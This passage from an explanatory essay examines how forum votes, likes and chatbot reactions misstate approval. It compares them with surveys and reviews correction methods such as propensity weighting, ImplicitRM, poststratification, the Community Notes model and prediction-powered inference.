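The experiment on moral dilemmas also permits a rough comparison between the forum's commenters and other people, because participants gave their first verdict before seeing anyone else's. About 59% of the participants who then saw the split must have initially agreed with the majority of commenters. This share follows from the rates at which participants weakened their verdicts: 27.3% among those who had sided with the minority, 7.9% among those who had sided with the majority, and 15.9% overall (0.41 × 27.3% + 0.59 × 7.9% = 15.9%).

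Chen and colleagues deliberately chose mostly close cases, which lowers this figure. In 105 of their 135 dilemmas, the minority verdict had between 30% and 50% of the comments, and in the other 30 it had less. If the minority averaged 40% in the close cases and 15% in the rest, a randomly chosen commenter would have been in the minority about 34% of the time. Outsiders were therefore only somewhat more likely than the commenters to disagree with the forum's majority, by roughly seven points. That difference is rough because the two averages are assumptions.

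The participants were 39 years old on average, and about half were men. They were probably more varied than the forum's commenters, but they were not a random sample of any country's adults.

For this comparison, Chen and colleagues counted the verdicts in comments rather than votes, because votes tend to concentrate on the majority or official verdict as people follow one another. The official verdict depends on the highest-voted comment, so it may match outsiders' judgments better or worse than the comment count does.

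*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample that better represents the United States. The researchers sorted 369,161 posts from the forum into 29 types of dilemma, such as broken promises and privacy violations. They then surveyed 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, who reported similar dilemmas in their own lives. They also checked that the forum's verdicts correspond closely to moral judgments, since people might call someone an asshole without thinking that person had done wrong.

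The survey supports using the forum as a source of everyday moral problems, but it compared the kinds of dilemmas people face, not their verdicts on the same posts. The forum's verdicts could still differ from those of Americans in general, partly because 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29.

### Opinions that members don't post

In 2019, a racist photo of Virginia's governor surfaced, and people on social media seemed united in condemnation. But a poll found that most Virginians, especially Black Virginians, favoured letting him stay in office. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) cite this case as an example of how misleading online discussion can be. They test one possible cause, Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence (described earlier), in which each person who keeps quiet makes their opinion look rarer.

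The researchers surveyed members of twelve political subreddits about contentious topics such as abortion and military spending. They used GPT-4 to generate the topics and two opposing views on each, and active members of two large subreddits checked that the topics belonged there. For each topic, participants picked the view they agreed with and estimated how many other members shared it. They then rated how likely they were to post their view and how likely to upvote someone else's comment expressing it.

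When participants thought they were in the minority, 72.1% of their answers showed no likelihood of posting, compared with about half when they thought the majority agreed with them. They said they were likely to upvote 65.4% of the views they thought were in the minority and 83.0% of those they thought most members shared.

The odds formula from earlier can be used to estimate how much this could matter. Suppose that 60% of members hold one view, 40% hold the other, and everyone knows which side is larger. If members upvote at the rates they stated, the majority's comment will get 0.60 × 0.830 upvotes per member and the minority's will get 0.40 × 0.654, so the majority's view will get 66% of the upvotes. If members of the majority are also twice as likely to post as members of the minority, they will write 75% of the comments. In this example, votes overstate the majority's share by 6 percentage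 points, while comments overstate it by 15.

Upvotes also let some silent members express their views. Participants said they were likely to upvote just over half of the minority views that they were unlikely to post. Upvotes are anonymous, but people may still withhold them from a view that few members share because they think it is less worth promoting.

These figures are tentative. The survey's 439 responses came from only 58 people, and the researchers had not planned the upvote analysis in advance. After they accounted for repeated answers from the same people and for how strongly people agreed with each view, the difference in upvoting was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The difference in posting was much clearer.

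The upvote figures are also stated intentions. Judging by the browsing logs described earlier, people who say they would upvote most comments they agree with surely overestimate how often they vote. The example depends only on the ratio between the two rates, but people may overestimate one more than the other. Behaviour can differ from intentions in other ways. In Oswald and colleagues' experiment, the commenters who felt furthest from their group's views wrote more, not less.

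Zhao and colleagues also compared what people post on r/politics with what its members believe. Of 218 active members they surveyed, 58.6% were liberal. The subreddit requires posts to link to news articles, and of the links the researchers could rate, 74.4% went to liberal-leaning outlets. That is about 1.4 liberals for every other member, but 2.9 links to liberal-leaning outlets for every other rated link. If everyone linked only to outlets on their own side, liberals would have to post about twice as many links per person as other members.

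Self-silencing could produce such a gap, but so could a few very active liberals. The subreddit's moderators also decide which outlets are acceptable. The researchers had no political rating for 41% of the 50,000 links they collected. The comparison concerns posts, so it doesn't show whether votes on r/politics are more liberal than its members.

### What members say they value

Surveys can also ask about a community as a whole. Weld, Zhang and Althoff asked Reddit users what they wanted from their communities and sorted the answers into 9 categories with 29 subcategories. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* compares their list with the values that GPT-4o identified in 16,000 highly upvoted comments. The upvoted comments reflected 4 of the 9 categories and 11 of the 29 subcategories.

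Much of the mismatch probably arises because the two methods measure different things. Weld and colleagues surveyed people about, for example, how diverse a community's members were and how included they felt. A single comment can't be diverse, so a community that values diversity can't show it by upvoting one. Members may also enjoy individual jokes but wish the forum had fewer of them. GPT-4o labelled 6,785 of the 16,000 comments, or 42%, as humorous.

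GPT-4o's labels are guesses about why each comment did well, and they may also be wrong. Two people checked 160 comments and found that 77% of the values the model had named were present. They disagreed most about whether a comment was "relatable". *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) criticises Weld and colleagues' survey for its limited size and selection bias.

In another survey, Reddit moderators most often said they wanted to encourage prosocial behaviour. But *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* finds that automatic measures of support, agreement and politeness missed an average of 82% of the values in highly upvoted comments. Moderators and voters may want different things, or moderators may take it for granted that a popular forum also has to be entertaining.

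### Likes, replies and the feed

Many platforms use reactions to predict what each user will respond to next. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the posts selected this way are the ones users say they want. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

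Participants rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking very slightly higher than the newest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the political tweets it chose lower (by 0.18). Yet in Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it. Time spent is therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people say they want.

The ranking used much more than likes, though. In April 2023, it predicted ten kinds of behaviour, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. People may reply to a post because it angers them, so replies and lingering could explain the result even if likes matched what people wanted.

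Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later studied the same site, by then called X, and looked at each type of reaction separately in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They surveyed 715 American users in autumn 2024 about their personal values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model identified the values expressed in posts, and the researchers calculated how strongly these correlated with each user's priorities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the values were in the same order in both, and 0 would mean no relation.

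| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values moderately well, while replies hardly matched them. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A feed can therefore conflict with users' values even when their likes match them, so the Twitter audit is only weak evidence against using likes to measure approval.

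Epstein and colleagues also looked at the total likes on each post. These totals matched participants' values less well than the participants' own likes did, because the totals came from everyone who had reacted. A like may be good evidence of what the person who gave it values, even if the total is poor evidence of what someone else values.

The figures for individual reactions are uncertain because they rest on 961 reactions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those were replies. The study also compared reactions with people's general values. Participants weren't asked whether they approved of the particular posts they had liked.

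### When a survey is the better standard

One objection to these comparisons is that surveys have biases too. Many people don't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. In the Twitter audit, 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national election survey. Participants may also get tired, and Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks. Some respondents give the answer that makes them look good (*social desirability bias*), for example by saying they want thoughtful discussion when they mostly upvote jokes.

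For this reason, economists have often trusted what people do more than what they say. But someone who upvotes jokes may sincerely think that the forum has too many of them, just as people can enjoy a snack and still wish they ate fewer. Their votes are better evidence of what they will click next, while their answers, if honest, are better evidence of the injunctive norm they would support.

Survey answers can also be one-sided. Milli and colleagues used participants' ratings to build an alternative feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's own ranking, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. The share of tweets hostile to the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The ratings may have measured approval accurately, but the feed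 would not satisfy someone who wanted a less divided public.

Non-response is easier to assess in a survey than in votes, because the researcher knows how many people received the question. Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 randomly chosen readers to judge a comment, and 600 answer, of whom 420 approve. Approval among everyone invited is then 42% if all the non-respondents disapprove and 82% if they all approve. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 readers upvoted and 120 downvoted. The same calculation gives a range of 2% to 98.8%, so without further assumptions a researcher can learn almost nothing from the votes about readers as a whole.

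A low response rate removes most of this advantage. If only 50 of the 1,000 readers answer and 35 of them approve, the share of all readers who approve could be anywhere from 3.5% to 98.5%. The researcher can still contact some of the people who didn't answer and offer them more money or a shorter questionnaire. Someone who has only vote totals can't do this, because they don't know who abstained.

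A survey is therefore the better measure of what share of a known group approves of something, if the researcher can draw a random sample, persuade most of those sampled to answer and keep the answers private. A survey that anyone can join lacks these strengths, as the vaccine surveys showed. Past clicks are usually a better guide than surveys to which posts will attract clicks. Votes may also be more honest than survey answers on embarrassing subjects, if people trust the site to keep their votes anonymous.

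Some platforms already combine reactions with stated preferences by asking users whether a particular post interests them. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms had trained models to predict these answers, and that using the predictions in rankings could keep users coming back. However, users answer much less often than they click, so the models have less data to learn from. The people who answer questions in a feed may also differ from those who don't, so unequal turnout could skew the answers too.

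Votes and surveys are the wrong standard for questions of fact. On a programming forum, surveying a random sample of readers could show which answer people find clearest, but someone would have to run the code to find out whether it works.

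## Which corrections work, and what do they assume?

Surveying a random sample of readers about every comment would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to correct the votes that platforms already have. Hiding scores and shuffling comments, discussed earlier, change how people vote. Most other corrections adjust the results afterwards, and each of these needs information that the vote totals don't contain.

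### Weighting votes by how rare they are

*Inverse propensity weighting* counts each vote in inverse proportion to its chance of having been cast. In the earlier example, 40% of a comment's 10,000 readers approve of it, but 5% of approvers and only 2% of disapprovers vote, so its 200 upvotes and 120 downvotes suggest 62.5% approval. One approver in 20 votes, so each upvote stands for 20 people. One disapprover in 50 votes, so each downvote stands for 50:

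200 × 20 = 4,000 approvers

120 × 50 = 6,000 disapprovers

The weighted votes give the correct answer, 40%. But to choose these weights, the platform would need to know how often approvers and disapprovers vote, which requires knowing what the people who didn't vote think of the comment.

The platform can observe only that 3.2% of readers voted. Weighting every vote equally, by 31.25, leaves apparent approval at 62.5%. Requiring the weighted votes to add up to 10,000 readers doesn't help either, because many pairs of voting rates meet that requirement.

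Weighting works when the voting rate depends on something the platform can observe. Suppose half of 10,000 readers are regulars, of whom 70% approve and 5% vote. The other half are casual visitors, of whom 30% approve and 1% vote. Within each group, voting is unrelated to opinion. The regulars cast 175 upvotes and 75 downvotes, and the casual visitors cast 15 and 35, so 63% of all votes are upvotes. If each regular's vote counts as 20 people and each casual visitor's as 100, the upvotes represent 3,500 + 1,500 people, or 50% of readers, which is the true approval rate.

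The correction makes the estimate less precise because a few votes now carry much of the weight. One casual visitor who clicks the wrong arrow moves the result by a percentage point. The number of equally weighted votes that would give the same precision is commonly approximated as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). Here that is 10,000² / 600,000, so the 300 weighted votes are about as precise as 167 equally weighted ones.

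Weighting cannot represent people who never vote, because it divides by their propensity to vote, which is zero. Logged-out visitors to Reddit are one such group. To include them, a researcher has to assume that they agree with some group of account holders.

### Two chances to be right

*Doubly robust estimation* adds a second model, which predicts each reader's opinion from what the platform knows about them. The estimate starts with the average prediction for all readers, and then uses the weighted votes to correct it:

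estimate = average prediction + (sum of weight × (vote − prediction)) / number of readers

An upvote counts as 1 and a downvote as 0. Suppose the opinion model is poor and predicts 60% approval for both regulars and casual visitors. Among the 250 regulars who voted, it predicts 150 upvotes, 25 too few. Among the 50 casual visitors who voted, it predicts 30, 15 too many. With weights of 20 for regulars and 100 for casual visitors, the correction is (20 × 25 − 100 × 15) / 10,000, or −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 60% to the correct 50%.

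The method also works if the weights are wrong but the opinion model is right, so the platform needs to get only one of them right. If the model correctly predicts 70% for regulars and 30% for casual visitors, its errors within each group add up to zero, so the weights make no difference.

But both models learn from the same voters. In the original example, approvers vote 2.5 times as often and the platform can't tell readers apart. The opinion model would then estimate approval at 62.5%, the share among voters, and the propensity model would assign everyone a voting rate of 3.2%, so the two models would agree even though both were wrong.

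### ImplicitRM and its four hidden groups

Chatbot developers often have even less to work with, because a heart or a copied answer can record only approval. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for this kind of data. Several of them work for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, and they presented the method at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Like the earlier formula for hearts, it treats a reaction as a product:

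reaction = approval × action

Approval is 1 if the user likes the answer, and action is 1 if the user is inclined to react. These two values place each user in one of four groups, only one of which is visible.

| Group | Likes the answer | Inclined to react | Visible reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
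| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

The method trains two models together. One estimates y, the chance that a user approves of a given answer, and the other estimates t, the chance that a user is inclined to react to it. When an answer gets no reaction, the method calculates how likely it is that the user approved anyway:

chance that a silent user approved = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

If y is 0.6 and t is 0.5, the chance that the silent user approved is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. The approval model is trained on this silence as 43% approval and 57% disapproval, whereas Meta's heart model counted every silence as 0. A similar calculation gives a 29% chance that the silent user was inclined to react, and the action model is trained on that figure. The new estimates of y and t produce new labels for the silent users, and the process repeats.

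The researchers tested the method on three public datasets of rated chatbot answers. They hid most of the ratings, trained models on the simulated reactions that remained, and measured how well each model recovered the real ratings. The table shows R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model's predictions account for.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
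| Silence counted as disapproval | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Basic weighting and doubly robust estimation helped little here and sometimes made results worse, because the researchers had to adapt them by counting silence as disapproval. ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, but its lead over the next-best method was modest, and another method had a smaller average error on two of them.

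The gains carried over when the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Another AI model judged the chatbot's answers to harmful requests from the HarmBench safety test. It rated 84% of answers safe when the reward model had counted silence as disapproval, 91% with the next-best method, and 93% with ImplicitRM.

The researchers simulated the reactions in these experiments from the ratings. Even in the sparsest test, 10% of the answers that deserved approval got a visible reaction, whereas Meta AI users send hearts for about 0.1% of messages.

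The simulation was also easier than real life because, by the paper's description, every approved answer had the same chance of a visible reaction. On a real platform, that chance can vary with the kind of answer. Bekker and Davis (2018) explain in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that when the chance is constant, a model that counts silence as disapproval underestimates approval overall but still ranks answers correctly. Part of ImplicitRM's lead in the table may therefore come from estimating the overall level of approval more accurately, which matters little for choosing between two answers. The safety results suggest that its rankings improved too.

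### One reaction rate, two explanations

The paper's title describes its reward models as unbiased, and the paper includes a proof that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of belonging to the four groups equal the true ones. But developers who knew those probabilities would already know how many silent users approved.

Suppose 0.1% of users react to an answer. Perhaps 50% of users were satisfied and 0.2% of those reacted, or perhaps only 5% were satisfied and 2% of those reacted. Both give a reaction rate of 0.1%, so even a billion more observations at the same rate couldn't show which is right. Yet under the method's formula, about 50% of the silent users approved in the first case and about 5% in the second.

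Approval and action are interchangeable in the equation, so if the two models swapped all their estimates, the predicted reactions would stay the same. Which model is measuring approval therefore can't be determined from the reactions alone. It depends on something else, such as the models' starting values or what the underlying language model has already learned. In the main tests, that language model was an existing reward model. The method still beat the simple baseline with general-purpose models instead, but those tests also used simulated reactions.

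Bekker and Davis describe the assumptions that could settle which explanation is right. A developer who knows from another source what share of users approve can divide the reaction rate by that share to get the rate at which approvers react. A survey finding that 50% of users were satisfied would rule out the second explanation. But if people react to some kinds of answer more readily than others, the developer would need such a figure for each kind.

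ImplicitRM also models which answers draw reactions, not which people react, because its action model takes the prompt and the answer as input but nothing about the user. If half of a chatbot's users enjoy flattery and sometimes send hearts, while the other half dislike it and never react to anything, the method might detect that flattering answers draw unusually many reactions for their quality. But it has no data from the other half, so it can't learn what they would have liked instead.

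### When the reactions themselves are wrong

*ImplicitRM* treats every reaction as real approval, and Wang and colleagues name accidental clicks as a problem for future work. An overlapping team, Wang, Pan and colleagues, had already addressed such errors in *CausalRM* in March 2026. *CausalRM* combines a correction for wrong labels with inverse propensity weighting, which adjusts for users being more likely to react to answers they feel strongly about.

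In the simplest case, where a share e of labels is reversed at random, the correction runs the earlier formula for such errors backwards:

true approval = (observed approval − e) / (1 − 2e)

With 20% of labels reversed, as in the earlier example, the correction turns an observed 68% back into 80%. But the result depends heavily on e. Assuming an error rate of 10% would give 72.5% from the same data.

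CausalRM's training formula is equivalent to ordinary training on error-free labels if its model of the errors is right. The reported improvements are 49.2% on the WildGuardMix safety test and 32.7% on HarmBench. ImplicitRM's gains on the same tests were smaller (15.3% and 10.5% for the Qwen2.5 chatbot), but the experiments differ, so this comparison doesn't show that CausalRM is better.

The two corrections solve separate problems. Removing accidental clicks gives a more accurate picture of what the people who react think. CausalRM uses propensities to generalize from those people to everyone else, so, like any other weighting method, it has difficulty when people's opinions affect whether they react.

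### Borrowing the population's shape

*Poststratification* starts with people instead of reactions. The researcher divides the *target population*, meaning the people whose approval is in question, into groups, or cells. The researcher then estimates opinion within each cell and averages the results according to each cell's share of the population:

estimate = (N₁ŷ₁ + N₂ŷ₂ + … + N_Jŷ_J) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_J)

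Here N is the number of people in a cell and ŷ is the estimated share of them who approve. If a sample is 93% male, and 45% of its men and 55% of its women support a candidate, raw support is 45.7%. Reweighting to an electorate that is 47% male gives 0.47 × 45 + 0.53 × 55, or 50.3%.

*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) is a famous test of correcting for a skewed sample. The researchers polled users of the Xbox game console during the last 45 days of the 2012 American presidential campaign. Anyone with an Xbox could take part, and 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews. Most were men, and 65% were under 30, compared with 19% of the electorate. The uncorrected answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

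The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in the previous election. That left about two respondents per cell, far too few for a reliable average. So they used *multilevel regression*, which estimates a cell with little data partly from similar cells. The estimate for older women in Ohio, for example, would use their own few answers along with those of older women in other states and younger women in Ohio. They took the size of each cell from exit polls of about 100,000 voters in 2008.

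On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Across the states and Washington, DC, the average error was 2.5 points. A badly skewed sample can therefore give a good estimate, at least when the question is closely tied to traits researchers can measure. Party and past vote, for example, predict a person's next vote extremely well. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) lists such strong predictors among the method's main requirements.

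The other requirement is that the people who answer resemble the rest of their cell. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) calls this the key assumption behind its related method. This assumption failed in the Xbox data when the cells were too crude. When Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted those polls for demographics alone, public opinion seemed to swing during the campaign. Much of the movement disappeared when they also adjusted for party, because Democrats and Republicans of the same age, sex and race had been answering at different rates, and those rates had changed.

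The same failure would occur with votes on comments. Suppose the 10,000 readers in the original example are half young and half old, and 60% of the young and 20% of the old approve. As before, 5% of approvers and 2% of disapprovers vote.

| | Approval among readers | Upvotes / downvotes | Approval among voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 150 / 40 | 79% |
| Old | 20% | 50 / 80 | 38% |
| All, unadjusted | 40% | 200 / 120 | 62.5% |
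| All, adjusted for age | 40% | – | 59% |

Adjusting for age corrects for young readers casting more of the votes, but it removes only about 4 of the 22.5 points of error. The rest arises because approvers vote more often than disapprovers of the same age. Adjusting for education or politics might remove more, but adjusting for any set of traits will not remove all of it if people vote mainly because they like the comment.

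Forums also lack the data that made the Xbox adjustment possible. Votes are anonymous to outsiders, and there is no census of a subreddit's readers. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) warns that using estimated cell sizes generally makes the results more variable, and that it requires a large random sample covering most of the cells. Reddit itself could use reading habits instead of demographics, since it knows how often each account visits and which subreddits it reads. It could then give more weight to voters whose reading habits resemble those of the majority who don't vote, but it would still have to assume that the two groups have similar opinions.

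### Asking for agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, corrects for political imbalance among its raters. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Under a simple majority rule, the political side with more raters could decide which notes appeared. On February 28, 2022, the programme, then called Birdwatch, switched to a model that selects notes people on both sides find helpful.

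The model predicts each rating from four terms, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) and others explain:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). The first term, μ, is the general tendency to give good ratings, and i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others. The terms f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everyone's viewpoint.

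The model infers viewpoints from which raters tend to like and dislike the same notes, without any labels for who is on the left or right. It chooses all the values so that the predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for extreme values. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets some other conditions.

Two invented notes show the difference from a plain average. Here μ is 0.2 and every rater is equally generous, so i_u is 0.

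| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, i_n | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Viewpoint, f_n | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rating from people with f_u = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Rating from people with f_u = −0.5 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Average if 90% of raters have f_u = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

A plain average ranks Note A higher because most of the raters came from the side that likes it. The model attributes much of that support to the raters' shared viewpoint, so only Note B is published. Scoring forum comments this way would make it harder for a brigade from one political side to push up the comments it favours.

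But the model fits only the ratings people gave, so it has no data on people who saw a note and moved on without rating it. Suppose that on each side, 40% of people find a note helpful, and 5% of those people rate it, compared with 2% of everyone else. Then 62.5% of raters on each side will say the note is helpful, and the model will count this as agreement across viewpoints. It can correct for having too many raters from one side, but not for people on both sides being more likely to rate a note if they find it helpful.

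Cross-viewpoint agreement also differs from majority approval. If 80% of a community approves of a comment but the other 20% form a distinct camp and strongly object, the model may give the comment a low i_n. That is sensible for choosing fact-checks that both sides will trust, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know what most members approve of.

The model includes only one dimension of disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid overfitting, since a more flexible model might fit chance patterns, and expects to add dimensions as it collects more data. For now, if raters also divide along a second line, such as country, the model has no separate term for it.

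### What evaluations of Community Notes have found

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, and attributes a fall in polarization to the new model. Raters had seen a banner announcing the change, so some may have rated differently because they knew one-sided support would no longer be enough. The comparison is weakened by Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four days before the switch, because people were probably also rating notes on different subjects afterward.

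The raters are still an unusual group. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small minority of contributors supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings between 2021 and 2025. They were selective about which notes they rated and much more politically polarised than contributors in general. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has allowed for viewpoint, and they add a measure of each rater's quality.

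*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) also weights the ratings differently. In tests on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, its version predicted the following week's ratings with an average error 5.7% smaller than the standard model's. Those ratings came from people who chose to rate, so the smaller error doesn't show that the model is more accurate about people who abstain.

The main criticism in most evaluations is that the model publishes too few notes. *The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. The median helpful note appeared more than 15 hours after the misleading post. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes only 9% of all notes.

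Laprevotte traces part of the problem to the penalty for extreme values, which is five times as strong for helpfulness as for viewpoint. It works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero:

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r is the note's helpfulness estimated from those ratings alone. A note with an r of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to clear the threshold of 0.40. With 20 ratings, its i_n is only 0.35.

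This caution prevents a few lucky or coordinated ratings from getting a bad note published, but it also makes the score depend on exposure again. In a reconstruction of X's model, Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every test except the one for helpfulness. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

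The paper proposes publishing a note once the ratings behind it are at least as strong, on both sides, as those behind five notes that X has already published. Applied to 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. It would make it harder for accounts to suppress good notes but easier for them to get notes of their choice published. One established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, while five accounts could get 17.7% of their targets published, up from 4.0%.

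### Asking people at random

To judge whether those extra notes were good, Laprevotte needed ratings from people who hadn't sought the notes out. Ordinary raters see a note because its post appeared in their feed, so they probably already have opinions on the subject. Community Notes therefore occasionally shows notes to users at random and labels the resulting ratings in its public data.

Laprevotte left these solicited ratings out of the publishing rule and used them only to check it. Among solicited ratings that were either helpful or not helpful, 85.8% were helpful for notes that only the new rule would publish, 86.5% for notes that only X published, and 92.0% for notes that both selected. The difference between the first two figures is small enough to be chance. The solicited ratings thus support the new rule's choices, although its extra notes did worse than X's published notes as a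 whole, for which 90.8% of these ratings were helpful.

A forum could show a random comment to one visitor in a thousand and ask whether they approved, so a comment's popularity wouldn't affect its chance of being selected. The platform would know each person's chance of being asked because it had set that chance itself. It could ask about rare subjects more often, say one time in 100 instead of one in 1,000, and then give those answers a tenth of the weight. This is inverse propensity weighting with a known probability of being shown the question, though the platform would still have to estimate each person's chance of answering it.

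People can still ignore the question. If those who like a comment are more likely to answer, the same selection bias returns, but it is milder because the platform knows who didn't answer and can remind them or offer a reward. Asking everyone can also reach people who wouldn't react on their own, as the retailers' email requests for reviews seem to have done.

X can ask random users of its programme for ratings and still learn little about people who don't use X, because they aren't in the pool it samples. To measure a community's norms, a forum would also have to sample logged-out readers and people who rarely visit.

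### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Random answers are accurate but scarce, and votes are plentiful but skewed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to combine the two kinds of data. They designed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many predictions from a machine learning model. A vote-based estimate of approval can take the place of the predictions:

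corrected estimate = average vote-based estimate for all comments − average error in the surveyed comments

Suppose a forum has 100,000 comments, and on average 80% of a comment's votes are upvotes. A researcher picks 400 comments at random and asks 50 randomly chosen readers of each, including those who never vote, whether they approve of it. In this sample, the average upvote share is 79%, but average approval among the surveyed readers is 64%, so votes overstate approval by 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from the forum's 80% gives a corrected estimate of 65%.

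The survey alone would have given 64%. The votes add the information that the 400 comments happened to be slightly less popular than the rest. They also make the estimate more precise. Its 95% confidence interval extends this far on each side:

1.96 × √(σ²_error/n + σ²_votes/N)

Here n is the number of surveyed comments (400) and N is the total number of comments (100,000). The standard deviations σ_error and σ_votes measure how much the error and the upvote share vary between comments. If σ_error is 10 points and σ_votes is 20, the interval is about ±1 point. If approval also has a standard deviation of 20 points, the survey alone would give an interval of about ±2 points, and the researcher would have to survey four times as many comments to match the combined estimate.

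A constant error does no harm here, however large, because the survey measures it. An error that varies a lot makes the votes less useful. If σ_error were 30 points, the combined interval would be about ±2.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the votes. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions little weight when they are poor.

The method works regardless of why people vote, because the measured error includes the effects of herding, ranking and unequal turnout. Its advantage over doubly robust estimation, which has a similar formula, is that the researcher chooses which comments and readers to include, and so doesn't have to estimate anyone's propensity from votes.

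Correcting a vote-based estimate with a survey assumes that the surveyed comments are a random sample of those the estimate covers, that the readers asked are a random sample of the target population, and that enough of them answer. If only enthusiasts reply, the survey will understate the error and the corrected estimate will still be too high. The vote-based estimate must also come from data other than the survey answers used to check it.

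The correction applies only to the average across comments. If votes overstate approval of jokes by 25 points and of serious comments by 5, subtracting 15 points from everything gives the right average for a forum with equal numbers of both. But it still overstates approval of jokes by 20 points relative to serious comments. A developer building preference data would therefore need to measure the error for each type separately. With 200 surveyed comments of each type and the same variation, the interval for each type's error would be about ±1.4 points.

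Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on data from astronomy, genomics, ecology and other fields, but not on votes. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) uses it to correct simulated survey answers with a small number of human ones. Applying the method to a forum would be cheap by the standards of AI development. The example above requires 20,000 answers, while the Stanford dataset alone has 385,563 pairs of comments.

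The table lists what each correction needs and how well researchers have tested it.

| Method | Bias it targets | Data it needs | Key assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | Some people or items get votes more often than others | Each vote's chance of being cast | The voting rates are right, and nobody's is zero | Mixed results on simulated reactions |
| Doubly robust estimation | Same | Voting rates and predicted opinions | At least one of the two models is right | Mixed results on simulated reactions |
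| ImplicitRM | Silence that looks like disapproval, and answers that draw more reactions | Answers, with and without reactions | The models can separate approval from the urge to react | Highest R² on three datasets, all with simulated reactions |
| CausalRM | Mistaken reactions, and strong feelings that prompt reactions | Reactions, error rates and voting rates | The models of errors and voting are right | Reported gains on two safety tests |
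| Poststratification | A skewed mix of voters | Voters' traits and the population's make-up | Voters resemble non-voters in the same cell | Within 0.6 points in the 2012 election |
| Community Notes model | One side supplying most of the raters | Many ratings from people who rate many notes | One dimension captures the main disagreement, and raters resemble abstainers | In use on X since 2022, but publishes only 9% of notes |
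| Random solicitation | People choosing what to rate | Control over whom the platform asks | Those who answer resemble those who don't | Used on X to check the quality of notes |
| Prediction-powered inference | Any error in the average vote-based estimate | Votes and a small random survey | The survey is random and most people answer | Proved mathematically and tested in several sciences, but not on votes |
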